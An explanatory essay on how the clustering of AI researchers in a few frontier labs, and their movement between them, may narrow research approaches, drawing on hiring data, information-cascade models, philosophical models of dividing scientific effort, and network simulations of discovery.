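# Research homogeneity and groupthink when leading AI researchers cluster in a few labs

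## What research homogeneity means, and how AI researchers are concentrated

Research homogeneity is the degree to which researchers work on the same problems with the same methods and assumptions. In artificial intelligence, the concern centres on a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest current capability and are known as frontier labs. These labs employ many of the researchers who build the most capable systems, and the researchers often move between them. This concentration and movement could lead researchers to share sound judgement, errors, or both, because one person can bring a good testing habit and a mistaken assumption to the same new job.

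### Agreement and its causes

Warranted consensus is agreement that exists because independent evidence supports the shared view. If five neighbours each weigh the same parcel on their own kitchen scales and all get two kilograms, they could be wrong only if all five scales had the same error.

Herding is agreement that arises because people copy one another's choices and give too little weight to their own evidence. For example, a visitor who has heard good things about an empty restaurant might still choose the one next door because it is full. The full restaurant's forty diners may represent only two independent opinions, if the first two chose it on its merits and the rest followed the crowd.

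Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decisions in close-knit groups whose members suppress doubts to keep agreement. For example, some old friends might set out on a mountain walk they have planned for months, even though two of them have seen a storm forecast, because neither wants to spoil the day by mentioning it. Unlike herding, which can happen among strangers who sincerely treat what others do as evidence, groupthink requires a group whose approval matters to its members. The doubters keep quiet but still have their doubts.

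A monoculture is a field in which one approach takes most of the effort and alternatives have little support. The term describes how effort is distributed, whatever the reason. If every farmer in a valley plants the same potato, one blight will take the whole crop, even if each farmer tested that potato and found it the best available. Philosophers of science use the term "division of cognitive labour" for the way a scientific community spreads its members over competing approaches. In a monoculture, that division is very lopsided. This can be a poor choice even when the consensus behind it is warranted, because an approach that nobody works on has no chance to improve.

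Agreement among labs can look the same from outside whether it comes from independent evidence, copying or undisclosed doubts. Suppose ten lab directors say that their next model should be a larger version of the last one, and that a trial of this idea gives the right answer seven times in ten. If all ten ran separate trials and every trial favoured the idea, someone who started at even odds should now put the odds at nearly 4,800 to 1 that the directors are right. If one director ran a trial that favoured the idea and the other nine copied her, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for any single favourable trial. If all ten ran separate trials, but three came out against the idea and those directors did not disclose their results, the odds are about 30 to 1. In all three cases, the directors make the same public statement and ten labs build larger models. Real trials are never fully independent,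 because labs read the same papers and use the same tests, but the arithmetic shows why a count of people who agree is weak evidence without some knowledge of how they came to agree.

### The technical vocabulary

Most of the agreement in dispute is about neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, with a number setting the strength of each connection. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples. In symbolic AI, people instead write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", and the program reasons from them.

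The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the neural network design behind most current AI systems. For each piece of a text, it computes how relevant the other pieces are, which lets it connect a pronoun to a name many sentences back. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* uses the transformer to show how little separates basic from applied research in AI, because companies built it into their own models almost at once and it became a crucial part of ChatGPT.

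A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, training data and computing power.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. A program can learn a board game this way by playing against itself and counting its wins. Conversation has no built-in score, so developers create one from human judgments. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the model towards answers the second network rates highly. A known weakness of this method is that people can prefer a wrong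 answer that looks right.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also makes a product more pleasant to use, so a company has two reasons to invest in it. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a group pursues over years.

### How many researchers, and where

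AI researchers were moving into companies long before the present boom. According to Brookings, which used Computing Research Association data, industry recruited 21% of AI doctorate holders in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. Life-science companies recruited between 30% and 40% of graduates over the same period. The AI figures are now old, and they cover companies of every kind, not only the leading labs.

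*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the best recent count, by the British data company Zeki Data. Using public information compiled in August 2026, Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. The count includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. It excludes managers and executives, which matters because managers decide much of what everyone else works on. Nolan notes that the count may be low because it relies on what people make public. Zeki also didn't count their peers outside the ten companies, so the figure supports the claim that many leading researchers work in a few companies, but not that most do.

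Total headcounts are easier to find but less informative about research. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the stock-market filing covered in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Much of such growth is outside research. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses career data, found that recruiting and human resources, finance and legal staff made up about a sixth of employees at six frontier labs. Barron's counted about 800 engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic who build systems inside customers' businesses, according to Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*.

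The evidence for OpenAI's total headcount is weak. The *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*, a recruitment vendor's publication that cites CNBC, reports growth from 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. The guide's figures seem rough, since its estimate for Anthropic in May 2026 was "3,000 to 5,000".

AI researchers are also concentrated geographically. In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang concluded in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent. This finding compares countries, each with many employers, so it does not show that researchers are concentrated in a few labs.

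### Movement between labs

Researchers who leave one frontier lab often join another. Zeki found that 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the twelve months before its analysis went to three direct rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The pattern was visible a year earlier in SignalFire's (2025) analysis, which drew on a database of more than 650 million professionals. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025).

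The table shows Zeki's figures on growth and hiring alongside SignalFire's retention rates. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes these rates as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later.

| Company | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure, same roles | Still employed after two years, all staff |
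|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Meta | no figure | 3 (2025) | 64% |

The hiring column partly reflects where researchers want to work. DeepMind's ratio, for example, fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. But a company that more than doubles its staff every year will have a high ratio almost automatically, because it hires many people and few have been there long enough to leave. Size also distorts the flows between pairs of companies, because a large lab has more people who could leave for a small one than the other way around. SignalFire's researchers acknowledged a similar problem with DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team, but still called the scale of the shift "striking".

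The labs also recruit from the same places. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, listed where three of them recruit. Google is the top source and Meta the second for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and all six of Anthropic's main sources appear on OpenAI's longer list. Google DeepMind's top source is transfers from within Google, followed by Meta.

Two departures from Google in June 2026 illustrate the ratios. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that both happened in the same week. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, went to OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture, the design of the networks themselves. He had joined Google in 2000, left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and returned in 2024 through a licensing deal, after which he co-led Gemini, Google's main family of models.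 Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* says the deal valued his company at $2.5 billion, while Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* gives a reported payment of $2.7 billion.

John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He had led the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Roy, Love and Metz reported in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* that he had recently been a key member of Google's effort on AI coding tools. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

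A researcher in Shazeer's position knows which designs a rival tried and dropped. This can save OpenAI a year of work if Google had good reason to drop a design, but if Google dropped it too early, both labs may now neglect it because of one set of experiments. Hiring figures don't show which of these happened.

Some people leave the big labs, and a few return. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, took about 20 former OpenAI employees to Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded in February 2025. According to Verdict, by January 2026 one co-founder had gone back to Meta, and another had left for OpenAI along with the start-up's technology chief. David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, has also left DeepMind, and his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, pursues reinforcement learning rather than large language models. Departures can therefore widen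 the range of approaches as well as spread a common one.

### Colleagues who disagree

Researchers who share an employer can still disagree, and staff counts don't capture that disagreement. Yann LeCun spent 12 years at Meta while arguing for world models, systems that build an internal simulation of the physical world. He left to pursue them, which he could not do adequately at a company focused on LLMs, according to reports cited by Verdict. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, favoured removing its chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 and later resigned over the company's commercial direction. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside their own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

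Career records also don't show whether a researcher joined Anthropic because they already shared its views on safety or adopted those views after joining. Researchers choosing labs that share their views would make each lab more uniform and the labs more different from each other, whereas learning from new colleagues, combined with frequent moves, would make all the labs more alike. Shared financial interests can also be mistaken for shared beliefs. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives that figure as the cost per person, per month, and many employees also hold stock options, so they have a large financial stake in the company's success.

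### People, methods and safety assumptions

"Homogeneous" can refer to three separate things, and a field can be uniform in one and varied in another.

Researchers may be alike in their training, professional networks and values. Career data can show training and networks reasonably well, but values hardly at all. People with different backgrounds can also end up doing similar work. Jumper has a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, and Shazeer made early contributions to Google's spelling corrector and advertising technology, but by 2026 Jumper was working on AI coding tools and Shazeer on Gemini.

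Researchers with different backgrounds may still use similar methods, and methods can spread without anybody changing jobs. Nur Ahmed, a co-author of the study behind the Brookings figures, told Eastwood in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* that younger academics will probably follow industry's lead if the tests that companies set become the accepted measure of progress. Researchers can track methods through publications, for instance with measures of thematic diversity, which score how many topics a body of work covers, how evenly it covers them, and how different they are. These measures capture less when companies restrict what they publish. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers. Merging research groups within a company can also change the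 mix of methods without changing who works there.

Safety assumptions are beliefs about what makes a model safe enough to train or release. Examples include the beliefs that RLHF will keep working when models know more than the people who rate their answers, and that tests before release will reveal dangerous behaviour. Labs with quite different architectures can share these beliefs, and two people on the same pretraining team can disagree about them. They are harder to observe than methods because a team can work for years on an assumption that nobody has written down. If every lab picks an inefficient architecture, the field loses time and money, but if they all rely on the same inadequate safety test, a dangerous model can pass at every lab, and none will have a better test with which to warn the others.

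## How individually reasonable choices lead a field to one approach

A field can crowd onto one approach even when everyone in it reasons well and nobody is afraid to speak up. Economists and philosophers of science have built small mathematical models of how this happens, and they reach different conclusions about the effect of self-interest. In the philosophers' models, the desire for credit leads researchers to spread out over several approaches, while in the economists' models the desire for profit leads firms to bunch together. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions, some of which fit AI labs much better than others.

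### Copying choices without seeing the evidence

An information cascade starts when a person does best to follow earlier choices regardless of her own evidence. Economists described the process in two separate papers in 1992. One of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), gives the example of 100 diners who arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. All of them start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each has also had a private tip. The tips are equally reliable and 99 of them favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes there. The second diner's tip cancels out hers, so he falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. The third learns nothing from his choice, since he would have gone to A with either tip. She is therefore in the same position he was and chooses A too, as does everyone after her for the same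 reason.

If the second diner had followed his own tip, the third would have known of two tips for B, including her own, and one for A, so she and everyone after her would have gone to B. Banerjee called the harm he does to later diners by ignoring his tip a "herd externality" (an externality is an effect of a decision on someone other than the person making it). The diners gain nothing by agreeing with each other. Banerjee contrasted them with the managers in an earlier model by Scharfstein and Stein, who copy one another to look competent to an employer. Researchers who pick a topic because it is "hot", one of Banerjee's examples, could be inferring from others' choices that it is promising, or copying them to look competent.

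*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such a group settles on the wrong choice. Suppose researchers choose in turn between two approaches, one of which is better, and they start with no reason to favour either. Each runs a private trial that picks the better approach 70% of the time. They see earlier choices but not earlier trial results, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

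The first researcher follows her trial. The second makes the same choice if his trial agrees with it and flips a coin if it doesn't. If the two choose the same approach, the third researcher can't tell whether the second followed his trial or a coin flip. On average, the matching choices favor that approach by odds of about 3 to 1. A contrary trial of her own only cuts the odds to about 1.3 to 1, so she joins them whatever her trial shows. The fourth researcher knows this, so learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. Every later researcher does the same. If the first two choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first.

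The first two people both choose the better approach 59.5% of the time and the worse one 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases they split, and the next pair starts over with the same odds. The group therefore settles on the wrong approach about 25% of the time (19.5/79). A majority vote of 101 independent trials would be wrong about once in 77,000 times. Even a majority vote of three would be right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the cascade, however many people join it.

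A respected leader can make this worse. If the first researcher's trials are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second researcher no longer flips a coin when their results conflict, because the first researcher's evidence is slightly better. Everyone follows the first researcher, and the group is right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues expected some scientific theories to spread this way, depending on their early supporters' reputations, because few scientists can check the evidence for every theory they accept.

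Cascades also break easily because they rest on little evidence. In the example, one public trial slightly weaker than a private one can make the next person consult her own results, even if a million people have already joined. For private trials that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that a group of 1,000 ends in the right cascade 81% of the time with no public evidence and 98% with an average of ten public trials.

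AI labs produce public evidence whenever they release a model and others test it. But most of this evidence concerns the approach the labs already chose, since a neglected approach yields few releases to test. Labs can also split their budgets between approaches. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that when people can choose from a continuous range, behaviour generally converges on the right answer, because the size of each choice reveals more about the evidence behind it. A lab that puts 10% of its budget into an alternative therefore reveals some of its evidence, but only to people who can see the budget. Whether agreement on scaling began as a cascade is an empirical question that the cascade model can't settle.

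### Credit as a reason to spread out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked whether reasonable scientists could still divide their work badly. He gave the example of Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysical calculations seemed to rule it out. Du Toit may have been unreasonable on the evidence of the time, but geology benefited from his persistence.

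Kitcher's model uses return functions, which give an approach's chance of success for each number of people working on it. Suppose 100 researchers share a goal and can pursue it in two ways. With n people, approach A succeeds with probability 0.8n/(n + 10) and approach B with probability 0.3n/(n + 10). The first ten researchers bring A's chance to 0.40, and the next ninety add only 0.33. If each researcher picks the more promising approach, all 100 work on A, and the chance of success is 0.727. If twenty of them move to B, A's chance falls only to 0.711, and B's is 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (0.289 × 0.8), or 0.769.

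Nobody has to order the twenty to move if each successful approach earns a fixed amount of credit, shared equally among the people working on it. A researcher on A can then expect 0.8/(n + 10) of that credit, and one on B can expect 0.3/(m + 10), where n and m are the numbers of people on A and B. The two are equal when about 77.3 people work on A. With 77 on A and 23 on B, nobody gains by switching, and this happens to be one of the two best splits, tied with 78 and 22. Kitcher concluded that ambition for a prize can do more for a community than high-minded devotion to the best-supported method.

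Science's priority rule is a harsher way to reward researchers. The first to make a discovery gets the credit, and everyone else gets little or nothing, however close they were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that this rule allocates effort especially well when a second success adds little to what society gained from the first. Suppose the rule applies in the example, and each approach is equally likely to succeed first when both would succeed. B becomes less attractive because A often beats it, and the researchers settle at 85 on A and 15 on B.

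| How the 100 researchers choose | On A | On B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising approach | 100 | 0 | 0.727 |
| A planner imposes an 80/20 split | 80 | 20 | 0.769 |
| Every success earns credit, shared equally within the approach | 77 | 23 | 0.769 |
| Only the first success earns credit | 85 | 15 | 0.767 |

These gains depend on B failing for different reasons from A. If B could succeed only when A would too, the 80/20 split would give a 0.711 chance of success, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Kitcher simplified in the opposite direction by assuming that the two approaches can never both succeed, which makes splitting look better. A second lab that trains a slightly different transformer therefore adds less than you would expect from its size.

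Kitcher found that a large community can get stuck on one method when methods need a critical mass of people to make progress. Suppose A and B still have ceilings of 0.8 and 0.3, but now each needs 30 people to reach its ceiling and achieves almost nothing with two or three. (In Kitcher's formula, the chance of success is the ceiling times 3s² − 2s³, where s is the number of people divided by 30.) With all 100 people on A, each can expect 0.008 units of credit, while one who leaves for B can expect only 0.001, so nobody leaves. But if a laboratory director moves twelve people together, each of them can expect 0.0088, and a thirteenth researcher now gains by joining them. The community eventually settles at 74 on A and 26 on B, and its chance of success rises from 0.80 to 0.86. Kitcher therefore saw some benefit in directors who can take their staff with them.

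Critics have questioned how much of real science these models cover. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule discourages replication, so its efficiency depends on first results being reliable. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, objected that the rule looks quite different when you consider how news of a discovery spreads. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, thought that Kitcher's and Strevens's models suited problems with a definite end, such as finding the structure of DNA, but that most research has no such end. In their own simulation, scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches that they can't see in advance. Groups made up only of followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another, and groups of "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others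 have tried, did much better than either.

### When a few employers decide

In Kitcher's model, researchers choose for themselves what to work on. Researchers at a frontier lab have some say in this, but managers assign most of the people and computing power, so the employer's incentives matter more than the researchers' own.

The labs have enough people for Kitcher's critical mass. The ten companies in Zeki's count average about 2,090 researchers and advanced engineers each, so a typical one could staff a serious team on an alternative without waiting for outsiders to join. Computing power is harder to divide. Kitcher showed that if an approach would absorb all the available resources before reaching its ceiling, the best policy is to put everything into the stronger one. This is a good argument for concentration within a lab that has enough computing power for only one training run at the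 largest scale, but a much weaker one for the field, which has enough for several. Even if each lab is right to back one approach, it doesn't follow that they should all back the same one.

A field with few employers also has few independent judgements about which approach is better. If ten directors each chose the better approach 70% of the time and voted, with a coin toss to break ties, the vote would be wrong about 10% of the time, even if none of them copied another. A director who listens to her researchers should do better than 70%, because she is pooling the results of many private trials. But if she sets the direction first and hires people who already agree with it, her thousands of staff add very little to her own judgement.

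A single employer could divide its own researchers in the same 77/23 split, and would want to if its only goal were for at least one approach to succeed. But moving 23 people off the main approach makes this year's model slightly worse, and a lab with rivals could lose customers to them straight away.

### Why firms neglect alternatives

In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu modelled this difference between present and future rewards. A scientist in the model divides her time between a technology already in use, such as petrol cars, and an alternative with no market yet, such as electric cars. Improving the petrol car earns her money immediately. Improving the electric car earns her money only if the market switches, and by then someone else has probably improved on her work. Society still benefits because the later improvement builds on hers, but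 she gets nothing, since inventors can build on a patented invention without paying for it if their own is sufficiently new.

The gap can be large. Suppose the scientist's chance of success on each technology rises with the square root of the time she gives it, and each improvement raises quality by a fifth. Suppose also that the alternative has an even chance of taking over, and that there is an 80% chance someone will improve on her work before then. Under Acemoglu's equations, a scientist who maximises her own income gives less than 1% of her time to the alternative, whereas a planner who values total output would have her give it about 12%. As the chance that others will improve on her work rises, she gives the alternative less time, while the planner would have her give it more.

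Acemoglu's partial remedy was a varied set of researchers, which a homogeneous field lacks. In a varied group, some will work on the alternative because they are better at it, enjoy it more, or expect the market to switch to it sooner than their colleagues do.

Samuel Kortum, another economist, suspected that Acemoglu's model had left out something more important. In *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012), he suggested that electric cars were poor because batteries were poor, and that batteries needed a large group of talented people learning from one another. If so, more competitors working on an alternative would attract researchers, whereas in Acemoglu's model competitors deter researchers. Kortum admitted that this was speculative, but it matches Kitcher's result about critical mass. Kortum also built a simplified model in which alternatives are easier to improve.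 In this model, too few researchers again work on the alternative, but ideally everyone would, so the market is more diverse than it should be. Neglect of alternatives and lack of diversity are therefore separate problems, even if they often occur together.

In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani concluded that competing firms put too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and tackle good problems too soon. In the 2016 version of the paper, they wrote that this would happen even if innovators' profits equalled the full social value of their innovations. Part of the reason is that a firm joining a popular problem takes some of its expected winnings from firms already working on it, but counts the whole amount as its own gain. In a 2017 talk, *The Direction of Innovation*, they added that firms ignore the future value of an unsolved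 problem, whereas a planner could leave the problem for later while people worked on something else.

A one-period version of the crowding problem shows why the economists and philosophers disagree. The 100 researchers and the formulas are the same, but A and B are now separate problems, both worth solving. The expected value of n people's work is 0.8n/(n + 10) on A and 0.3n/(n + 10) on B. Researchers who share the rewards equally still settle at 77 on A and 23 on B, but the total value is highest at 64 and 36, so A has 13 people too many. In the earlier case, 23 people on B were enough because A and B were two routes to one goal, and a success on B added nothing if A also succeeded. B needs more people here because every solution adds value.

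Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms can err both by racing towards easy projects of lower value and by taking on difficult inventions because they can keep a larger share of the value. Patents and prizes may not correct this, because a good policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't, which would be very hard for a regulator to do.

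### Which assumptions fit AI labs

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) applied these three economic models to AI and added a source of increasing returns. Once graphics chips designed for video games had made deep learning (neural networks with many layers) practical at scale, it drew money, data and computing infrastructure, which made it still more attractive. In the worked example, each extra person on A lowers everyone's share of the credit, which eventually makes B worth trying. If extra people and money make A more productive for everyone, this pressure towards B weakens or disappears.

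Strevens's condition, that a second success adds little, fits a published discovery better than a commercial model. Several labs sell competing models, so the second to reach some capability can still earn a good deal from it. Acemoglu's assumption that others benefit from early work fits rather well, since OpenAI used Google's transformer in ChatGPT. Researchers' frequent moves between labs strengthen the effect, because a company that pays for years of work on an alternative can lose the team to a rival just before the work succeeds.

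Secrecy gives a lab more reason to try an unusual approach, because it can hope to keep more of the profit. But its rivals then see only what it builds, not what it tried and dropped, which is the condition for a cascade. Researchers who change jobs can undo some of this by bringing their evidence with them. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that a person who can observe two groups with opposite cascades may break one of the cascades, and suggested that it may be best to keep groups separate at first and combine them later. If labs exchange people constantly, they may agree before any of them has gathered much evidence of its own.

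Acemoglu's model probably applies even more strongly to alignment research. RLHF, like a better petrol car, improves a product already on sale. A method for supervising models that know more than the people rating their answers would be useful mostly later, and it would benefit every lab, including those that did not help fund it. A lab that considers only its own returns will therefore tend to underinvest in such methods, even if its directors fully expect to need them.

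## Whether close contact among researchers helps or hinders discovery

A group can abandon the better approach even when its members try to avoid an information cascade by sharing their evidence as well as their choices. If everyone sees every result, the same run of bad luck can discourage them all at once. Philosophers found this effect in simple simulations. Social scientists have since tested related ideas on real groups, with conflicting results.

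### How sharing results can backfire

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagined four medical researchers choosing between an established treatment and a new one. The new treatment is better, but they don't know this. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one, and only their work produces evidence about it.

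Suppose both trials go slightly against the new treatment, with results that were each 40% likely if it is better and 60% likely if it is worse. Once all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody favours the new treatment any more, so nobody tests it again. If it is in fact better, the group never discovers its mistake. Two such results would both occur 16% of the time if the treatment were better. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have run another trial.

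The danger grows if the trials continue. Suppose each trial gives the right result 60% of the time, and the researchers keep testing the new treatment as long as any of them favours it. If they share all their results, they eventually give up on it 44% of the time. The most optimistic researcher would give up just as often if she worked alone, because when everyone has the same evidence, she is always the last to stop favouring the treatment. If the two who start on the new treatment work separately, she still gives up 44% of the time and her less confident colleague gives up 67% of the time, but both give up only 30% of the time. But the other two researchers then never hear about a success, so the group needs some contact.

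Zollman looked for the right amount of contact using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He compared three patterns of communication in small groups. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of the two people beside her. A wheel is a cycle in which one member also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The researchers start with random beliefs about a new approach, try whichever approach they favour, and update their beliefs using their own results and the others they can see. A run ends when everyone has abandoned the new approach or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

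Across 10,000 runs, groups in the cycle found the better approach most often, followed by those in the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest. Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. In the complete network of six, a disappointing result made about four times as many people switch as in the most reliable network. When only one person was still testing the new approach, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have nobody testing it in the next round.

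Bala and Goyal had found that adding a "royal family" of famous researchers, whose results everyone reads, to an infinitely long line of researchers could mislead a community that would otherwise have been certain to find the truth. But the complete network, which has no central figure, did worse than the wheel, which has one. Among networks of six researchers, the share of possible connections in use predicted failure, while an uneven spread of connections did not. A famous researcher does harm in this model by giving everyone the same results, whereas in a cascade the leader's reputation can be enough to mislead others.

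In Zollman's model, sparse communication protects only against the error of rejecting a new approach that is better than the old one. When the old approach is better, all networks settle on it, and extra connections affect only how quickly they do so.

Research on peptic ulcers is an often-cited real-life example. Two bacteriologists suggested in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, while a rival theory blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Few researchers looked again until Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979. He and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

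If fewer people had read Palmer's study, somebody might have repeated it sooner with a different stain. Some philosophers doubt this story because nobody has properly shown that the bacterial theory was popular before 1954, and if few researchers held it, the study can't have driven many away. A similar mistake is easy to imagine in AI, where a lab that tries an unfamiliar architecture with unsuitable training settings can get an equally convincing negative result. A researcher who then joins a rival lab may remember that the architecture failed but not which settings were used.

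### How hard the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulation with a much wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two approaches success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which made them very hard to tell apart. Even with 1,000 attempts per researcher in each round, a researcher using the better approach would get results that made it look worse about 46% of the time.

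The cycle's advantage disappears on easier problems. In groups of ten, Rosenstock and colleagues found that it was under two percentage points when the better approach succeeded 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5%. A round of 1,000 attempts makes the better approach look worse about 25% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Larger groups also gained little from the cycle. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny gap between the approaches, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Few fields would accept taking about a hundred times as long to avoid an error that occurs less than 1% of the time.

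The effect is therefore largest when the approaches are nearly equal, the researchers are few, and each round produces little data. Rosenstock and colleagues noted that the practical advice would be odd, since researchers would have to share less data exactly when good data is scarce. They preferred keeping some people at work on the less promising approach and requiring more data before anyone drops it.

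Zollman had found a version of the first remedy himself in a 2010 model, where strong initial opinions also kept a group from giving up too early. But stubborn researchers who rarely hear from one another may never agree, so a community shouldn't combine strong opinions with limited communication.

Occasionally trying options that seem worse also helps. In a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, one option always yields 0, while the other yields 1 on average but varies so much that a single attempt produces a loss about 46% of the time. The cycle did better than the complete network when eight researchers tried the option they thought worse only 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they tried it 35% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both advantages shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. This suggests that a company can share everything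 internally without hindering discovery if it reserves some computing power for ideas that its leaders doubt.

### Which AI questions are hard enough

Many questions in AI research are too easy for the Zollman effect to matter. If two ways of training a small network differ noticeably, thousands of people can afford to compare them repeatedly until the answer is clear. Researchers lose almost nothing by sharing those results as widely as possible.

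Questions that only a full-size training run can answer are much closer to Zollman's case. Few companies can afford such a run, and each run produces a single model that differs from the last in many ways, so it is hard to say which change helped. Some alignment questions are even harder to answer. For example, it is hard to test whether RLHF will keep working on models that know more than the people rating their answers before such models exist.

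The labs' secrecy probably doesn't give them the benefits of Zollman's cycle, in which neighbours report every result, including failures. Labs mostly see only what their rivals release, as in a cascade. Inside each lab, colleagues can share far more, so the same unlucky run may discourage thousands of them.

Commercial interests further weaken the case for separation. In 2015, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner took a model like Zollman's and added biased members, who push their own view whatever the evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues report that more connected networks then did better. A company with a product to sell may be less biased than these members, but people who hear only from the company will find it hard to tell whether it is.

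### Copying and collaborating

Researchers in Zollman's model have two options, but most research offers many more, and a good solution often combines parts that work badly on their own. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated such a problem. Their agents copied a neighbour's solution if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried small changes. In a fully connected group, everyone soon adopted the same decent solution, which left little to combine. Agents arranged in a lattice, where each saw only a few neighbours, found better solutions in the long run.

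Experiments with people gave the opposite result. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 worked on a shared search problem. The problem had features that should have favoured networks that spread information slowly, but faster networks did better. Mason and Watts attributed this to the players' decisions about when to explore and when to use a known solution. In an earlier experiment that Mason also worked on, published in 2008, less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches, so the question was far from settled.

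Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic simulated ten networks in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016). Whether groups did better when information spread quickly or slowly depended on how people learned from each other. When people copy the most successful person they can see, slow networks do better because fast ones lead everyone to copy the same early leader. Fast networks do better when people adopt the solution that most others propose, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* A likely reason is that a solution then needs wide support before it can spread, which leaves more time for alternatives.

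AI labs probably resemble the first case more. When one company's model leads the rankings, its rivals have a strong reason to study that model and little reason to study the average lab's work.

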